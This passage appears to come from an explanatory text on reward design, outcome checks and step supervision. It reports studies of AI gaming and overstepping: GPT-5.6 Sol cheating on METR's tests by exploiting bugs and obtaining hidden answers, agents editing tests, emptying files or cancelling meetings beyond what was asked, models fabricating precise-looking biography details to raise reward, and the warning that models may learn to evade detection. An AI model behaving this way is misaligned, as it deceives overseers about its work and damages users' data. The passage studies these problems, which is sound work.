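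Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, giving the learner a single state from a policy trained on the true reward. They compared it with GAIL, which also received an action and the next state, and with a much simpler method that rewards states for having features like those of the observed state. The scores below are averages over three runs, except the score for the policy trained on the true reward.

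| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Reward for resemblance | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Run forwards (HalfCheetah) | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Run backwards (HalfCheetah) | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hop forwards, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Learning to run from a single state is remarkable, but these states included joint speeds, which a photograph would not show. The simpler method also beat Deep RLSP on three of the four tasks, so simulating the past was not necessary for running. Simulating the past mattered more for balancing on the front leg, an unusual skill that Deep RLSP learned fairly well from one state and the simpler method did not learn.

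None of these larger tests checked for side effects such as a broken vase, so the evidence that the idea prevents them comes only from very small worlds. In Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, Deep RLSP recovered the desired behaviour wherever the original algorithm had, but it used hand-written features. Lindner and colleagues also found the backward models hard to train.

### Passing the check by unwanted means

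A programmed outcome check has the same limitation as a photograph cropped to the coaster, because it covers only what its author thought to test. As of 2026, this has become a practical problem in measuring what language models can do.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one case, the model obtained hidden material containing the expected answer.

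| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR treats the same attempts, and METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It reports that it detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but it gives no percentage and says the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. METR also warns that future models might show less cheating because they have learned to evade detection.

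An agent can also cause damage while doing what the user asked. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, then tested for the requested result and for a particular kind of damage. In one task, the user wanted to merge one file into another without merging the same content again on a later run. The agent prevented the repeat merge by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change.

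On average, the agents completed 95.1 per cent of the tasks, but only 37.0 per cent without the damage. Chen and colleagues adjusted the requests until an agent caused harm and then kept 150 of the 1,046 resulting tasks, so these rates do not represent everyday use. Still, the result shows that testing for the requested outcome can miss most of the damage.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives lower figures for office work. It tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change they made with a list of authorised changes. An unauthorised change might be cancelling a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel only one. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first and the goal automatically counted as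 met. For clear requests alone, it was 4.1 per cent.

The models differed much more in side effects than in success. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met about 88 per cent of the goals, so their success rates barely distinguish them, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent.

Training can make such behaviour worse when the reward allows it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a model trained to write biographies using a reward with three components. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The model added dates, names and places that looked precise but were often wrong. The total reward looked high, so the problem was visible only in the separate scores.

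### Supervising steps instead of results

If the result doesn't show how the learner got there, a supervisor can judge the steps instead. A supervisor watching the mug can object to the push that sends it into the vase, even if the final photograph will show only the coaster. For language models, developers train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of the reasoning or each action.

Steps can contain information that results lack. Overman and Bayati cite work by Lightman and colleagues in which supervising the steps of mathematical reasoning outperformed supervising only the final answer. *hacktrace (2026)* finds a similar advantage in detecting shortcuts on coding problems where the model can edit the tests. A detector's score is how often it ranks a shortcut above honest work, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors trained on successful shortcuts scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at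 recognising attempts, while those trained on the behaviour itself scored between 0.962 and 0.998. Most of the successful shortcuts came from three problems, which may have made them poor training data, but the gap remained in a comparison designed to account for this.

However, a model can also learn to exploit a step scorer. In an experiment in *VeriGate* (2026), training on step scores alone made those scores rise quickly while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The model wrote well-structured steps that contained basic errors. To address this, *VeriGate* trains on answer correctness and uses step scores only when correctness gives no signal, as when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong.

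Judging steps also removes some of the freedom that made success examples attractive. A supervisor who favours familiar steps will sometimes reject a good unfamiliar one. If the supervisor rejects each good unfamiliar step with a probability of one in ten, independently of the others, a new solution with 20 such steps has a 12 per cent chance of passing without an objection. This kind of supervision could easily have discouraged the Go variations that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer, because expert players did not use them. Experts would also have had trouble judging those moves one at a time.

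Rewarding *milestones*, intermediate results that a program can verify, leaves the agent more freedom. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) proposes this for agents that operate mobile apps, because such agents exploit the biases of step scorers without making real progress. For the robot at the table, a milestone might be that the mug has passed the bowl and the vase is still standing. The robot could then pass the bowl on either side or take a route nobody had considered. But if the person instead wrote "the mug is to the left of the bowl", the robot would again have to take the expert's detour.

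The supervisor can also reject harmful steps and leave all others unscored. This protects the vase and leaves every safe route open, including unfamiliar ones. This method works only if the supervisor recognises the harm in time, which is easy when the mug is heading for the vase and much harder when an agent changes a line of code whose effects appear a week later.
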